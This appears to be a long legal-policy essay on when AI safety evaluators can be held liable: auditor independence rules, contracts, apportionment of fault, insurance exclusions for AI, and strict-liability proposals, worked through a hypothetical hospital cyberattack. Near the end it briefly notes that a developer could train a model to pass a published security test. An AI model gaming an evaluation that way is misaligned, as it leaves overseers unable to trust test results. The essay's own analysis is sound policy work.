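After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, American lawmakers dealt with the issue of auditors who also advise their clients. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and an email about the meeting suggested that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year.

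An investigation by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on deals with two sets of partnerships, LJM and Chewco. Enron used such deals to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen then audited those accounts, so it could not call the deals improper without criticizing its own advice.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a public company's auditor from also providing it with certain services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit and performing management functions. The auditor may still provide services that aren't on the list, such as most tax advice, if the board's audit committee approves them first. The lead audit partner must rotate off the audit after five years. A firm also can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top financial officer worked for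 the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year.

Researchers disagree about how much the ban on consulting achieved. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, reviewed the studies in 2005 and concluded that most had found no link between consulting fees and worse audits, which suggests that Enron may not have been typical. One explanation is that auditors already cared about their reputations. Another is that fees are easier to measure than an auditor's decision not to ask a question.

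A similar ban could do more harm in AI. A public company barred from buying a computer system from its auditor can buy one from hundreds of other firms. Far fewer people know how to get past a new model's safeguards, and they are often the best people to suggest fixes. If each could only test or only advise, developers would have fewer good testers and advisers. But a small group of evaluators with few possible clients also has more reason to go easy on a design it helped create.

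### When a recommendation becomes the auditor's own work

The main independence rules draw the line in different places.

| Law | Auditing one's own work | Moving between employers | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Banned if the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated what it would audit | No job talks with the client during the audit; 12-month wait for the client's former staff who had a material role in the subject | Banned if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence; a reasonable audit fee is allowed |
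| Illinois | No express ban | No rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Banned if the auditor helped to use, develop or distribute the tool | No employment relationship during the audit | No direct or material indirect financial interest |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and related SEC rules | Bans a list of services to audit clients | One-year wait before certain members of the audit team take top financial jobs at the client | No direct or material indirect financial interest; no fee that depends on the result |

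California's rule fits the hospital evaluator's case most closely. If the evaluator's work had been a covered audit, the patients would argue that it "materially designed" the narrow filter and then judged the result. The evaluator would argue that it only made a recommendation. Much would depend on who wrote the list of requests to block, as with the evaluator's duty of care to the patients.

But AB 1405 also requires auditors to give some advice. For each deficiency, the audit report must describe, if appropriate, measures that would reasonably address it. Suppose an auditor finds in 2029 that a filter lets through too many attacks, and the developer follows its recommendation to lower the filter's threshold and retest it. If that recommendation made the filter the auditor's own work, an auditor that recommended a fix could not audit the developer again the following year. A court would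 be unlikely to read the law that way.

The result should change if the auditor spends two weeks with the developer's engineers, chooses the new threshold and writes the code, because that goes well beyond describing a measure. In cases between these two, lawyers will argue over the word "materially". An auditor can reduce the risk by stating what the repair must achieve, such as a filter that stops at least 95 of 100 test attacks, and leaving the developer to design it. The auditor should also record who chose the final design.

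Illinois also requires the auditor to include any recommendations it has if it finds material departures from the act. The act does not expressly ban auditors from reviewing their own work, but it calls for an "independent audit" that follows "generally accepted auditing standards", and accountants' standards have long treated reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence. An Illinois court could therefore reach much the same result as California, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on the lack of an express ban.

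California lets licensed accountants follow their profession's rules in place of AB 1405's independence standards. Those rules let accountants give audit clients some advice if the client makes the management decisions and has someone competent to oversee the work. An accounting firm and a specialist such as Apollo could therefore face different independence standards when giving similar advice to the same developer.

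The rules on financial ties are also open to interpretation. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free credits for its models, which METR used to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits paid for computing and did not give METR a share in OpenAI, so they probably wouldn't count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois act. Under California's broader test, it would also matter whether the relationship could reasonably be expected to affect METR's judgment. METR could argue that the credits were used up in the investigation and gave it no reason to favor OpenAI. Accenture would find that test harder to meet if it performed a covered audit of Anthropic, because the two companies run a joint business group.

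California also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. Under the final law, an auditor can't discuss a job with the developer during the audit but can join the developer a week after it ends. Because developers pay very well, an auditor might be tempted to make a good impression during the audit even if no one mentions a job.

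### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for notified bodies, the organizations that EU countries designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems. Under Article 31, which has applied since August 2025, a notified body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do other work, particularly consultancy, that could compromise their independence in assessing those systems.

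The rule also covers products that the notified body did not help design. A firm that designed hiring software for one company could have trouble becoming a notified body for another company's system, even though it would not be reviewing its own work. California would let the firm audit the second company's system if it had no conflicting relationship with that company.

Article 31 also requires notified bodies to carry suitable liability insurance unless their country accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. Insurance makes it more likely that a successful claim will be paid, but it does not determine who can bring one. That can differ between EU countries, as the litigation over the PIP breast implants showed.

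Most AI evaluators are not notified bodies. The EU requires assessment by a notified body for only some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices that already need a certificate. A general-purpose model like the one in the hospital case does not need a notified body's approval just because it is powerful.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive also doesn't cover most evaluators, though it does cover those that supply a component, such as a filter's code. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has someone else design a product and then markets that product under its own name. A developer that buys design advice and releases the model under its own name is therefore the manufacturer. The adviser could also be liable if it substantially modified the product outside the manufacturer's control.

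A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European patients who sue an evaluator for carelessness therefore depend on national rules about fault and causation.

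### What happens when an auditor breaks the rules

In California, the state would act first. The Government Operations Agency can investigate a registered auditor and, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the finding, remove it from the registry. From 2029, a removed auditor could not sell covered audits. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general, who might sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which California is using against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

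In Illinois, an auditor's conflict of interest would expose the developer to a penalty, because the act requires the developer to obtain an independent audit. The penalty can be up to $1 million for a first violation. A penalized developer would have good reason to demand the money from an auditor that had hidden the conflict.

A victim who wants damages needs some other legal basis. Courts are reluctant to find a private right to sue in a statute that doesn't mention one. In Touche Ross v. Redington (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a law that required stockbrokers to file financial reports with regulators. A brokerage had failed, and those trying to recover its customers' losses said its accountants had audited the reports badly. The Court held that the law gave the plaintiffs no right to sue the accountants, because Congress wrote it to help regulators supervise brokers. AB 1405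 similarly provides for registration, investigation and referral, and does not mention damages.

Someone harmed when an auditor breaks a statutory rule can use the violation as evidence in a negligence case. California law presumes that someone who violated a statute was careless if the violation caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the statute aimed to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it aimed to protect. Illinois courts let a jury treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. In both states, the victim must still show that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

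A claim based on a broken rule can fail if the rule was meant to prevent a different kind of harm, as in the English case Gorris v Scott (1874). A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but lawmakers had required pens to stop animals from spreading disease, so the sheep's owner could not win by relying on the breach. An AI auditor could argue that AB 1405 was written to protect the clients and officials who use an auditor's reports, not to protect hospital patients from criminals. The patients would answer that many of the state laws behind those audits exist to protect the public.

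They would also have to connect the conflict of interest to the attack. Suppose the hospital evaluator broke an independence rule by judging its own filter, but ran every test a careful outsider would have run. If the outsider would have missed the flaw too, the conflict made no difference. The conflict matters much more if the evaluator skipped an obvious test of the filter, because jurors then have a reason to think it didn't want to find a flaw.

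AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign a statement that the audit followed the law, and signing a false one could be worse for the auditor than the conflict of interest itself. If the auditor knew it was reviewing its own design when it signed, someone entitled to rely on the statement might sue for fraud. The auditor would have a good defense to that claim if it had honestly misjudged whether its advice was "material."

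Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the technical standards that California identifies for IVOs would not by itself establish liability. The word "solely" in that clause still lets a claimant argue that the failure, together with other evidence, shows carelessness.

### Whether an audit protects the developer

Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers more protection from liability than the final law does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving them civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that an approved private organization had certified. A later version replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Lawmakers dropped the presumption too, and under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not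 conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

In the hospital case, immunity would have ended the patients' claim against the developer as soon as it produced a valid certificate, while the presumption would have made them prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Because the presumption protected only developers, patients would have had more reason to sue the organization that issued the certificate. Under the final law, jurors can consider the audit with the other evidence and decide how much weight it deserves.

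Mondaq suggests that an audit may give a company some protection, but acknowledges that the clause is unclear. The protection looks modest because American courts already let defendants show that they followed industry standards, and an audit under SB 813 would be similar evidence. The clause also doesn't specify which side the audit must help. If an auditor listed a weak filter as a deficiency and the developer ignored the finding, the patients would show the jury the report.

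No developer can use the clause yet, because the agency has not finished identifying the standards that an audit must follow. An audit that a developer commissions this month under the White House accord could still be evidence under the ordinary rules, but it would not benefit from SB 813.

A developer that defends itself in court by pointing to an audit may strengthen a case against the auditor. Its executives would testify that they released the model because a respected outsider had found the controls adequate. Patients suing the auditor under section 324A, the rule on negligent undertaking, could use that testimony to show that the client relied on the audit, which is one of the three alternative links the rule allows.

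### Bills in Congress and the meaning of "developer"

Federal law doesn't yet require any of these audits. According to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require measures such as independent audits and testing before release, but none has become law. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so evaluators don't have to comply with it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, so the government could not punish one that broke the bill's rules by revoking its license. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. The final wording could determine whether California's ban on auditing one's own work survives, and possibly whether victims can still bring some claims under state law.

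Another proposal could affect advisers more directly by changing who counts as a developer. Under SB 53 and the Illinois act, a frontier developer is someone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. An evaluator that tests the finished model or suggests a filter for it doesn't meet that definition. The EU's AI Act places the main obligations on the "provider", which develops a system or has one developed and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An outside adviser normally doesn't do that.

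The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability claims against developers. It would define "developer" more broadly, to include a person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. The hospital evaluator did not design the whole model. But a filter that determines which requests get an answer is part of the system that users receive, so a claimant could argue that its designer helped design the system.

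That argument would be unlikely to succeed against an evaluator that sent the developer a list of weaknesses, because finding a flaw in a system is not designing it. An evaluator that recommended the narrow filter could say that the developer did the designing when it chose and built the final version. An evaluator that wrote the filter's code would struggle to rebut the argument, since the definition covers people who code a system as well as those who design it. Congress could expressly exclude evaluators who only test and recommend, while still covering those who supply part of the product.

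## Working out who pays: contracts, shared fault and insurance

None of these laws caps an evaluator's liability. A contract can, but only for claims by people who agreed to it, and the hospital and its patients did not. The same mistake could therefore cost the evaluator at most its $450,000 fee if the developer sues, but $26.5 million if the victims do.

### The engagement contract

Engagement contracts for AI evaluations are mostly private. The clauses below are common in professional work, with invented wording for the hospital case.

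| Clause | Example | Whom it binds | Effect on the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Three weeks of testing for help with cyberattacks, and advice on safeguards" | Evaluator and developer | Does not bind them, but a court will read it to see what the evaluator took on |
| Permitted reliance | "Only the developer may rely on this report" | The developer, and anyone who signs a letter accepting the terms | Little, because their injury claim need not depend on having read the report |
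| Liability cap | "Total liability will not exceed the fees paid" | The developer | None |
| Indemnity | "The developer will reimburse the evaluator for claims by others" | The developer | None; they can still sue the evaluator, which must then collect from the developer |
| Confidentiality | "The evaluator will not disclose test results" | The evaluator and its staff | A court can still order the evaluator to produce its logs |
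| Publication rights | "The developer may redact trade secrets" | Evaluator and developer | None directly, but a redaction can make a public summary misleading |

Courts often enforce caps on liability in contracts between businesses. In Markborough v. Superior Court (1991), a property developer had hired an engineering firm to design an artificial lake, and the lake's liner failed. Repairs cost more than $5 million, but the contract limited the firm's liability to its fee of $67,640. The California Court of Appeal enforced the limit because the property developer had a chance to negotiate it, even though the two sides never discussed it. Caps generally don't protect an evaluator that commits fraud. New York's courts also refuse to apply them to gross negligence. Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992) applied this rule to a fire alarm company whose dispatcher ignored alarm signals from a burning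 skyscraper.

A broad cap also protects the evaluator if the victims sue only the developer. A developer that pays them can usually demand a contribution from anyone else at fault. If the cap covers contribution claims, the developer can't collect more than $450,000 from the evaluator.

If victims sue the evaluator, an indemnity lets it recover from the developer what it pays them. But if the evaluator has paid $26.5 million and the developer is a startup with $6 million left, the evaluator will be at least $20.5 million short. The clause should also state clearly that it covers the evaluator's own carelessness, because courts read indemnities narrowly on that point.

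Large companies often ask their suppliers for an indemnity. An evaluator that signed one could have to pay the developer's share of a loss as well as its own. Its insurer might refuse to cover the developer's share, since many policies exclude debts that exist only because the policyholder promised to pay them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance that, if a court demands the evaluator's records, the evaluator will tell the developer where the law allows and ask the court to protect sensitive material. They also list ways for a developer to control an evaluator's notes, such as banning offsite copies and setting rules for deletion. Those controls could hurt the evaluator later, because its notes may be the only proof that it warned the developer about the filter. Leaving a copy with an outside custodian would preserve that proof without the evaluator having to keep a copy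 it could lose.

Publication rights can affect liability too. Charnock and colleagues report that in the summer 2026 investigation at OpenAI, the company could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. If the hospital developer had the same right and deleted a sentence saying that the tests ran under the old refusal rule, the summary would mislead readers under the evaluator's name. An evaluator that accepts broad redaction rights should keep the right to withdraw its name from the published version.

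### Claims by the developer

The developer's simplest claim is that the evaluator did not do the work with reasonable skill. American courts generally read a promise of reasonable skill into contracts for professional services, even if it isn't written down. The developer might try to recover the cost of a new filter, the refunds it gave customers and the compensation it paid to victims. Many contracts exclude some of these losses. If the developer sued for negligence, a court could also reduce the award because the developer's own staff had been careless.

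A developer that had lost $30 million would look for a claim that the cap doesn't cover. Breach of confidence is often one, because companies that share trade secrets commonly insist on leaving it out of the cap. If someone stole a tester's laptop and posted the prompts that defeat the filter, the developer could sue over the leak even if the evaluator's advice had been excellent. Some of the controls that Charnock and colleagues describe therefore protect the evaluator as well. For example, an evaluator that has to work on the developer's own devices doesn't take away files that it could lose.

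A developer might also sue because it dislikes the result. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that contests a good-faith audit after its share price falls. No AI developer is known to have done this, but manufacturers have sued product testers. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". A trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall, and awarded Bose about $115,000. In Bose v. Consumers Union (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for the magazine's publisher because Bose had not proved that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

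Suzuki got further when it sued the same publisher for reporting in 1988 that the Suzuki Samurai rolled over too easily. There was evidence that the car passed the usual driving course and that the testers then changed the course until the car tipped. A federal appeals court decided that a jury should hear the case. The parties settled in 2004 without any payment, after eight years of litigation. AI testers also change their methods when a first attempt finds nothing, often for good reasons, and they should write down those reasons at the time.

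Consumers Union had no contract with Bose or Suzuki, but an evaluator that promised not to publish without permission can be sued for breaking that promise even if its report is entirely true. A safe harbor in the contract would protect the evaluator from that claim only if it also covered publication.

### When the client was also a wrongdoer

An evaluator sued by its client may have a complete defense if the client's managers were dishonest. Under this defense, called *in pari delicto* (Latin for "in equal fault"), courts won't help one wrongdoer recover money from another.

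The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP* (2010). Refco, a brokerage firm, sold shares to the public in August 2005. Two months later it disclosed that its chief executive had used loans to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debt, and soon filed for bankruptcy. A trustee acting for its creditors sued Refco's accountants, banks and law firm, alleging that they had helped with the fraud or carelessly missed it. The court considered the case together with a suit that shareholders of the insurer AIG had brought on the company's behalf, alleging that AIG's auditor, PwC, had negligently failed to detect a fraud by senior officers.

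The court sided with the outside firms. Companies act through their managers, so the law treats a manager's fraud as the company's own. That rule also applied to the trustee and the shareholders, because they were suing on the companies' behalf. The court compared them to an arsonist who gets burned and sues the fire department. It recognized an exception for fraud by managers who have "totally abandoned" the company's interests, such as by looting it. But a fraud that helps the company attract customers or raise money does not qualify, even if its discovery later ruins the company.

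Judge Carmen Ciparick objected in dissent that this effectively immunizes auditors whenever an insider commits fraud. Some other states protect auditors less. New Jersey lets innocent shareholders recover from a negligent auditor through the company. Pennsylvania keeps the defense for negligent auditors but denies it to those that colluded with the managers.

In the hospital case, much would depend on what the developer's executives had done. If they secretly gave the evaluator a safer model than the one they planned to sell, so that a clean summary would help them raise money, a New York court would probably reject the developer's claim that the evaluator should have noticed. If the executives were merely careless about the release, *Kirschner* would fit poorly, and their carelessness would more likely reduce the award than defeat the claim.

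The defense is especially useful after a bankruptcy, because a trustee has no reason to stay on good terms with evaluators. It does not work against innocent victims. PwC could defeat AIG's own claim, but it had already paid $97.5 million to settle with AIG investors who sued on their own behalf.

### Dividing $40 million

Suppose the hospital and its patients win all the damages they ask for, and jurors assign 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the attacker and 10% to the evaluator. Nobody can find the attacker, so the victims seek their damages from the developer and the evaluator.

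Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole loss from any one defendant, which must then pursue the others for their shares. States use many versions of these rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Most the evaluator must pay the victims | Compared with its fee | Amount above a $5 million policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
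| Several liability | 10% of $40 million | $4 million | 9 times | None |
| Several liability, ignoring the attacker | 10/70 of $40 million | $5.7 million | 13 times | $0.7 million |
| Several liability, plus the attacker's share | 40% of $40 million | $16 million | 36 times | $11 million |
| California: joint for economic loss, several for noneconomic loss | $25 million + 10% of $15 million | $26.5 million | 59 times | $21.5 million |
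| Full joint and several liability | All of the loss | $40 million | 89 times | $35 million |

Full joint liability used to be the normal American rule, and a few states, including Maryland and Virginia, still have it. California limited it in 1986, when voters passed Proposition 51. A court quoted in Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* called the measure a compromise between protecting victims from insolvent wrongdoers and the apparent unfairness of letting someone only slightly to blame owe everything. Under California's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, each defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, but the older rule still applies to economic losses.

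The second and third rows show why lawyers argue about whether to count a criminal's fault. California lets a careless defendant count it. Midpage's summary of *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) cites *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), in which a man was attacked in a bar's parking lot. Jurors put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar. An evaluator's lawyers would hope for a similar division, since 30% is a small share of the fault for someone who deliberately attacked a hospital.

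In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court also held that jurors could assign part of the fault to an employee who committed a crime. The employee had sexually assaulted a child, and the family sued the employer for poor hiring and supervision. The court admitted that the statute left room for doubt on this point.

Under the Restatement (Third), by contrast, a defendant whose job was to guard against the crime is liable for the criminal's share as well as its own, which produces the $16 million figure. The hospital evaluator tested whether the model helped with cyberattacks, so the patients would ask any court that might accept this rule to apply it.

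All these figures assume that the hospital can recover its own losses. If $10 million of the economic loss were lost income, and a court refused to award it because it was purely financial, the most the evaluator could owe in California would fall to $16.5 million.

The evaluator could also owe the full $40 million if it had lied. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), jurors had found a sheriff's deputy 20% responsible for the death of a man he had pinned to the ground. The California Supreme Court held him liable for all $8 million of the noneconomic damages, because section 1431.2 does not reduce what people owe for intentional wrongs. The same reasoning could apply to an evaluator that committed fraud. Lewis Brisbois notes that an intentional wrongdoer also can't claim contribution from the others at fault.

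### Getting money back from the developer

A careless evaluator that has paid more than its share can claim contribution. If the attacker is missing, a California court would normally divide his share of the economic loss between the developer and the evaluator six to one, in proportion to their own fault. The developer would bear about $21.4 million of the $25 million economic loss, and the evaluator about $3.6 million. The evaluator would also owe its $1.5 million of noneconomic damages, so it would pay about $5.1 million in total.

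That is close to the $5 million policy, but the evaluator may have to pay the $26.5 million first. It also bears the risk that the developer can't pay. If the developer had only $10 million left, the evaluator would lose at least $16.5 million.

An early settlement by the developer could leave the evaluator worse off. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3933*, a standard jury instruction, jurors still count the fault of a defendant that has settled. If the developer settled for $20 million before trial, California courts would credit only 62.5% of the payment, or $12.5 million, against economic loss, because economic loss makes up 62.5% of the total damages here. The evaluator could still owe the other $12.5 million of economic loss plus its own $1.5 million, or $14 million in total.

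If a judge approves the settlement as made in good faith, the evaluator also loses its right to contribution from the developer. A written indemnity generally survives the settlement, so an evaluator should try to get one even from a client that seems certain to stay solvent.

### What insurers cover

Unlike a notified body in the EU, the hospital evaluator decided for itself whether to buy insurance. Its $5 million policy might not fully cover the $4 million it would owe under several liability, because many professional policies count lawyers' fees toward the limit. If the defense cost $1.5 million, only $3.5 million would be left for the victims.

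Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers careless work. Many of these policies exclude bodily injury, which businesses usually insure through a general liability policy. But general liability policies often exclude professional services. If bad advice led to a patient's injury, both policies could exclude the claim, even if neither has a specific exclusion for AI.

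Insurers are now also adding exclusions for AI. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard forms that many American insurers use, has introduced three optional exclusions. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained machine-learning model that can create content, including text and code, which clearly includes the model in the hospital case.

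An exclusion from the insurer Berkley would hurt evaluators more because it is meant for E&O policies. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Evaluators use AI models in most of their work, so a policy with this wording would not cover most of what they do.

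It is not yet clear how many insurers will adopt such terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected most types of policy to get some version of an AI exclusion quickly, though she thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading court decision has interpreted the new wording. Policies that don't mention AI may still cover it, but the law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also quietly narrowing coverage by changing definitions. An evaluator should therefore read the definition of "professional services" as closely as the exclusions.

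Timing is another problem, because E&O policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, no matter when the policyholder did the work. If the evaluator finished its tests in 2026 and the patients sued in 2028, the 2028 policy would normally apply, including any AI exclusion the insurer had added by then. Many policies let the holder keep a likely claim under the existing terms by reporting it early, so the evaluator should report it as soon as it learns of the attack.

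Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The National Law Review mentions Munich Re and the startup Armilla, which works with the Lloyd's insurance market. Brundage and colleagues think that insurance suits the ordinary risks of deploying and using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. An evaluator of advanced models may therefore have trouble finding a high coverage limit that it can afford on a $450,000 engagement. Brundage and colleagues also warn that liability out of proportion to fees could lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems.

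If the evaluator has few assets besides its $5 million policy, the victims' lawyers may offer to settle with it for that amount. In California, an insurer that unreasonably refuses such an offer can be liable for the whole judgment, including the part above the policy limit. The evaluator should therefore ask its insurer in writing to accept.

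## How much liability evaluators should carry

The hospital evaluator earned $450,000 and, under California's rules, could owe the victims $26.5 million. Whether that is too much depends on the purpose of the liability. One purpose is to compensate victims, but an evaluator with a $5 million insurance policy and few other assets can't cover most of a $40 million loss. Another is to encourage evaluators to be careful, but once a potential judgment exceeds what a firm could ever pay, increasing it adds little incentive because the firm would go bankrupt either way.

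Scholars have argued since the 1980s about how much liability evaluators should carry, mostly with auditors and investors in mind. More recent writers have asked whether the same answers suit AI.

### Strict liability with a limit

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (2001), the law professor Frank Partnoy proposed making gatekeepers strictly liable whenever a client pays damages for securities fraud. An auditor could no longer avoid liability by proving that it had investigated reasonably, as section 11 now allows. It could limit its share to a percentage of the client's damages if it disclosed that percentage, and the law would set a minimum percentage.

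In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) argues that reputation does not discipline gatekeepers enough, because a firm may rationally sacrifice its reputation when the profit exceeds the cost. He also thinks courts waste money deciding whether an auditor met a vague standard of care. Under strict liability, the auditor pays whether or not it met that standard, so it can decide which precautions are worth their cost.

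Langenbucher cites John Coffee for the view that negligence liability and public oversight are enough, but notes that he also proposed strict liability. As Partnoy describes that proposal, auditors would act as insurers of the accounts they certify, and only lawyers would keep a fault-based rule. Coffee would cap an auditor's liability at perhaps ten times the most it had recently earned from the client in a year.

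Both scholars' limits are easy to apply to a developer and its evaluator, although neither scholar was writing about AI or injured patients. The table assumes that the evaluator earned $450,000 from the developer that year.

| Damages the developer pays | Evaluator's share at 5% | Most the evaluator could owe under a cap of ten times its fee |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100,000 | $2 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $4.5 million |
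| $1 billion | $50 million | $4.5 million |

Partnoy objects that a cap based on fees does not depend on how much harm the client did, so gatekeepers would take too little care over the worst frauds and too much over trivial ones, since they would owe the same multiple even for a $100 fraud. The second objection fails if the multiple is only a ceiling, but the first is serious for AI. An evaluator paid $450,000 to test a customer service chatbot would have the same cap as one paid $450,000 to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

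Coffee answers that a percentage of a huge loss could bankrupt the gatekeeper. Partnoy replies that real settlements were much smaller than the losses in Coffee's examples. Average settlements in securities class actions ranged from about $15 million to $24 million between 2000 and 2002, excluding one settlement of $3.5 billion. This reply is less convincing for AI, because there is no record of past settlements and the worst losses might be very large. An evaluator could insure against a $4.5 million claim but probably not a $50 million one.

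They also disagree about letting the parties negotiate. Coffee doubted that a handful of big accounting firms would compete to accept more liability, and thought managers might prefer an auditor with little at stake because it would be easier to persuade. Partnoy takes the point about managers seriously, so he wants a legal minimum. But he thinks investors could judge from a published percentage how firmly the auditor stands behind the accounts. Similarly, a hospital choosing between two AI models would learn more from seeing that one model's evaluator had accepted 10% of the developer's liability and the other's 1% than from two summaries that both reported "no evidence" of danger.

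### Who pays for the extra liability

An evaluator that faces more liability will charge more. Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) weighs how liability improves gatekeepers' incentives against how it can harm the markets they serve. As Langenbucher summarizes his argument, an auditor that can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge them all a fee that reflects the average risk. Honest clients then pay for other people's fraud, and some may leave the market.

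Suppose ten developers each want an evaluation, and the evaluator must pay the full $40 million if an attack follows. Nine developers are careful and have a 1% chance of causing such an attack, so the expected cost is $400,000 each. The tenth is careless and has a 20% chance, so its expected cost is $8 million. If the evaluator can't tell them apart, it has to add $1.16 million to every bill. That is almost three times the expected cost for a careful developer, which may decide to go without an evaluation if it is voluntary. If all nine do, the evaluator's only remaining client is the careless developer.

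Unlike an accountant facing a skilled fraudster, an AI evaluator is hired partly to find out which developers are careless, so it may be able to charge those developers more. Limiting liability also shrinks the problem. With a 5% share, the average charge in this example falls to $58,000, which is unlikely to drive anyone away. Hamdani's warning is therefore a good argument against unlimited strict liability, particularly for startups, but a much weaker one against the limited versions.

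Liability can also change what gatekeepers write. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017), one recognized flaw of such liability is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape it than to prevent wrongdoing. For example, an evaluator can protect itself by adding exclusions to a report without doing any more testing.

### Langenbucher's case against strict liability for AI

Langenbucher thinks the usual objections to strict liability are stronger for AI. Financial auditors and their clients share a settled vocabulary, but AI researchers still dispute what "fairness" or "explainability" means. Lawsuits over such terms are therefore unpredictable, which makes both litigation and insurance expensive. Evaluators who fear liability may then recommend precautions that cost more than they are worth. Evaluators also usually see only part of a system, so another party could often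 prevent the harm for less money.

Partnoy draws the opposite conclusion from the same vagueness. If nobody can say what a careful audit looks like, he would hold auditors strictly liable, whether or not they were careful. This works when the harm is obvious, as when an attacker locks a hospital's files. It does not work for a bias audit if the parties can't agree on whether the hiring tool was biased, because even strict liability applies only if something went wrong.

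The argument about access is better, at least for evaluators that only test. A tester with three weeks and no view of the developer's internal logs can't do much about a flaw it couldn't see. But the hospital evaluator proposed the narrow filter itself, and it didn't need access to the whole company to check that proposal properly. An evaluator can rely less on Langenbucher's point as it does more of the design work.

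Under her alternative, evaluators would publish their testing standards and methods in general terms and give each developer a certificate or score that did not reveal confidential details. They would have to meet accreditation and independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies. Inside the developer, something like an audit committee, with members who understand AI, would deal with the evaluator so that the evaluator did not have to answer to the managers it was judging.

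Langenbucher acknowledges that publishing methods would reduce an evaluator's competitive advantage and could lock in standards too early. In security testing, a developer could also train its model to pass a published test, or an attacker could learn what nobody had checked. Publishing the number and kinds of attempts the evaluator made would be safer than publishing the prompts.

Accreditation does not guarantee good work. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, yet it never discovered the unapproved gel during its repeated visits to PIP. EU rules now require notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits, which directly addresses one way PIP deceived its auditors. Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits here, since the patients' claims are still in court, but a better inspection rule does not compensate people who have already been hurt.

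Lawmakers have so far mostly been cautious about expanding auditors' liability. According to Langenbucher, neither the United States nor Germany has made auditors strictly liable to third parties in financial markets, even after Enron and the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard. Germany raised the caps on what auditors owe their own clients and removed them for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue.

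### Safe harbors for evaluators and developers

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor for good-faith testing and auditing, to keep auditors willing to examine the riskiest systems. It would protect an evaluator from certain lawsuits and from having its account suspended for trying to make a model misbehave. To qualify, the evaluator would have to test under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and follow established best practices.

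They also insist that the safe harbor must not create a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. In the hospital case, a law could formally meet this condition by releasing the evaluator only if the developer remained liable for the whole loss. But if the developer were a startup with $6 million left, the victims of a $40 million attack would still be mostly uncompensated. To avoid the gap in practice, a legislature would have to make the developer carry insurance or post security before the evaluator got its protection.

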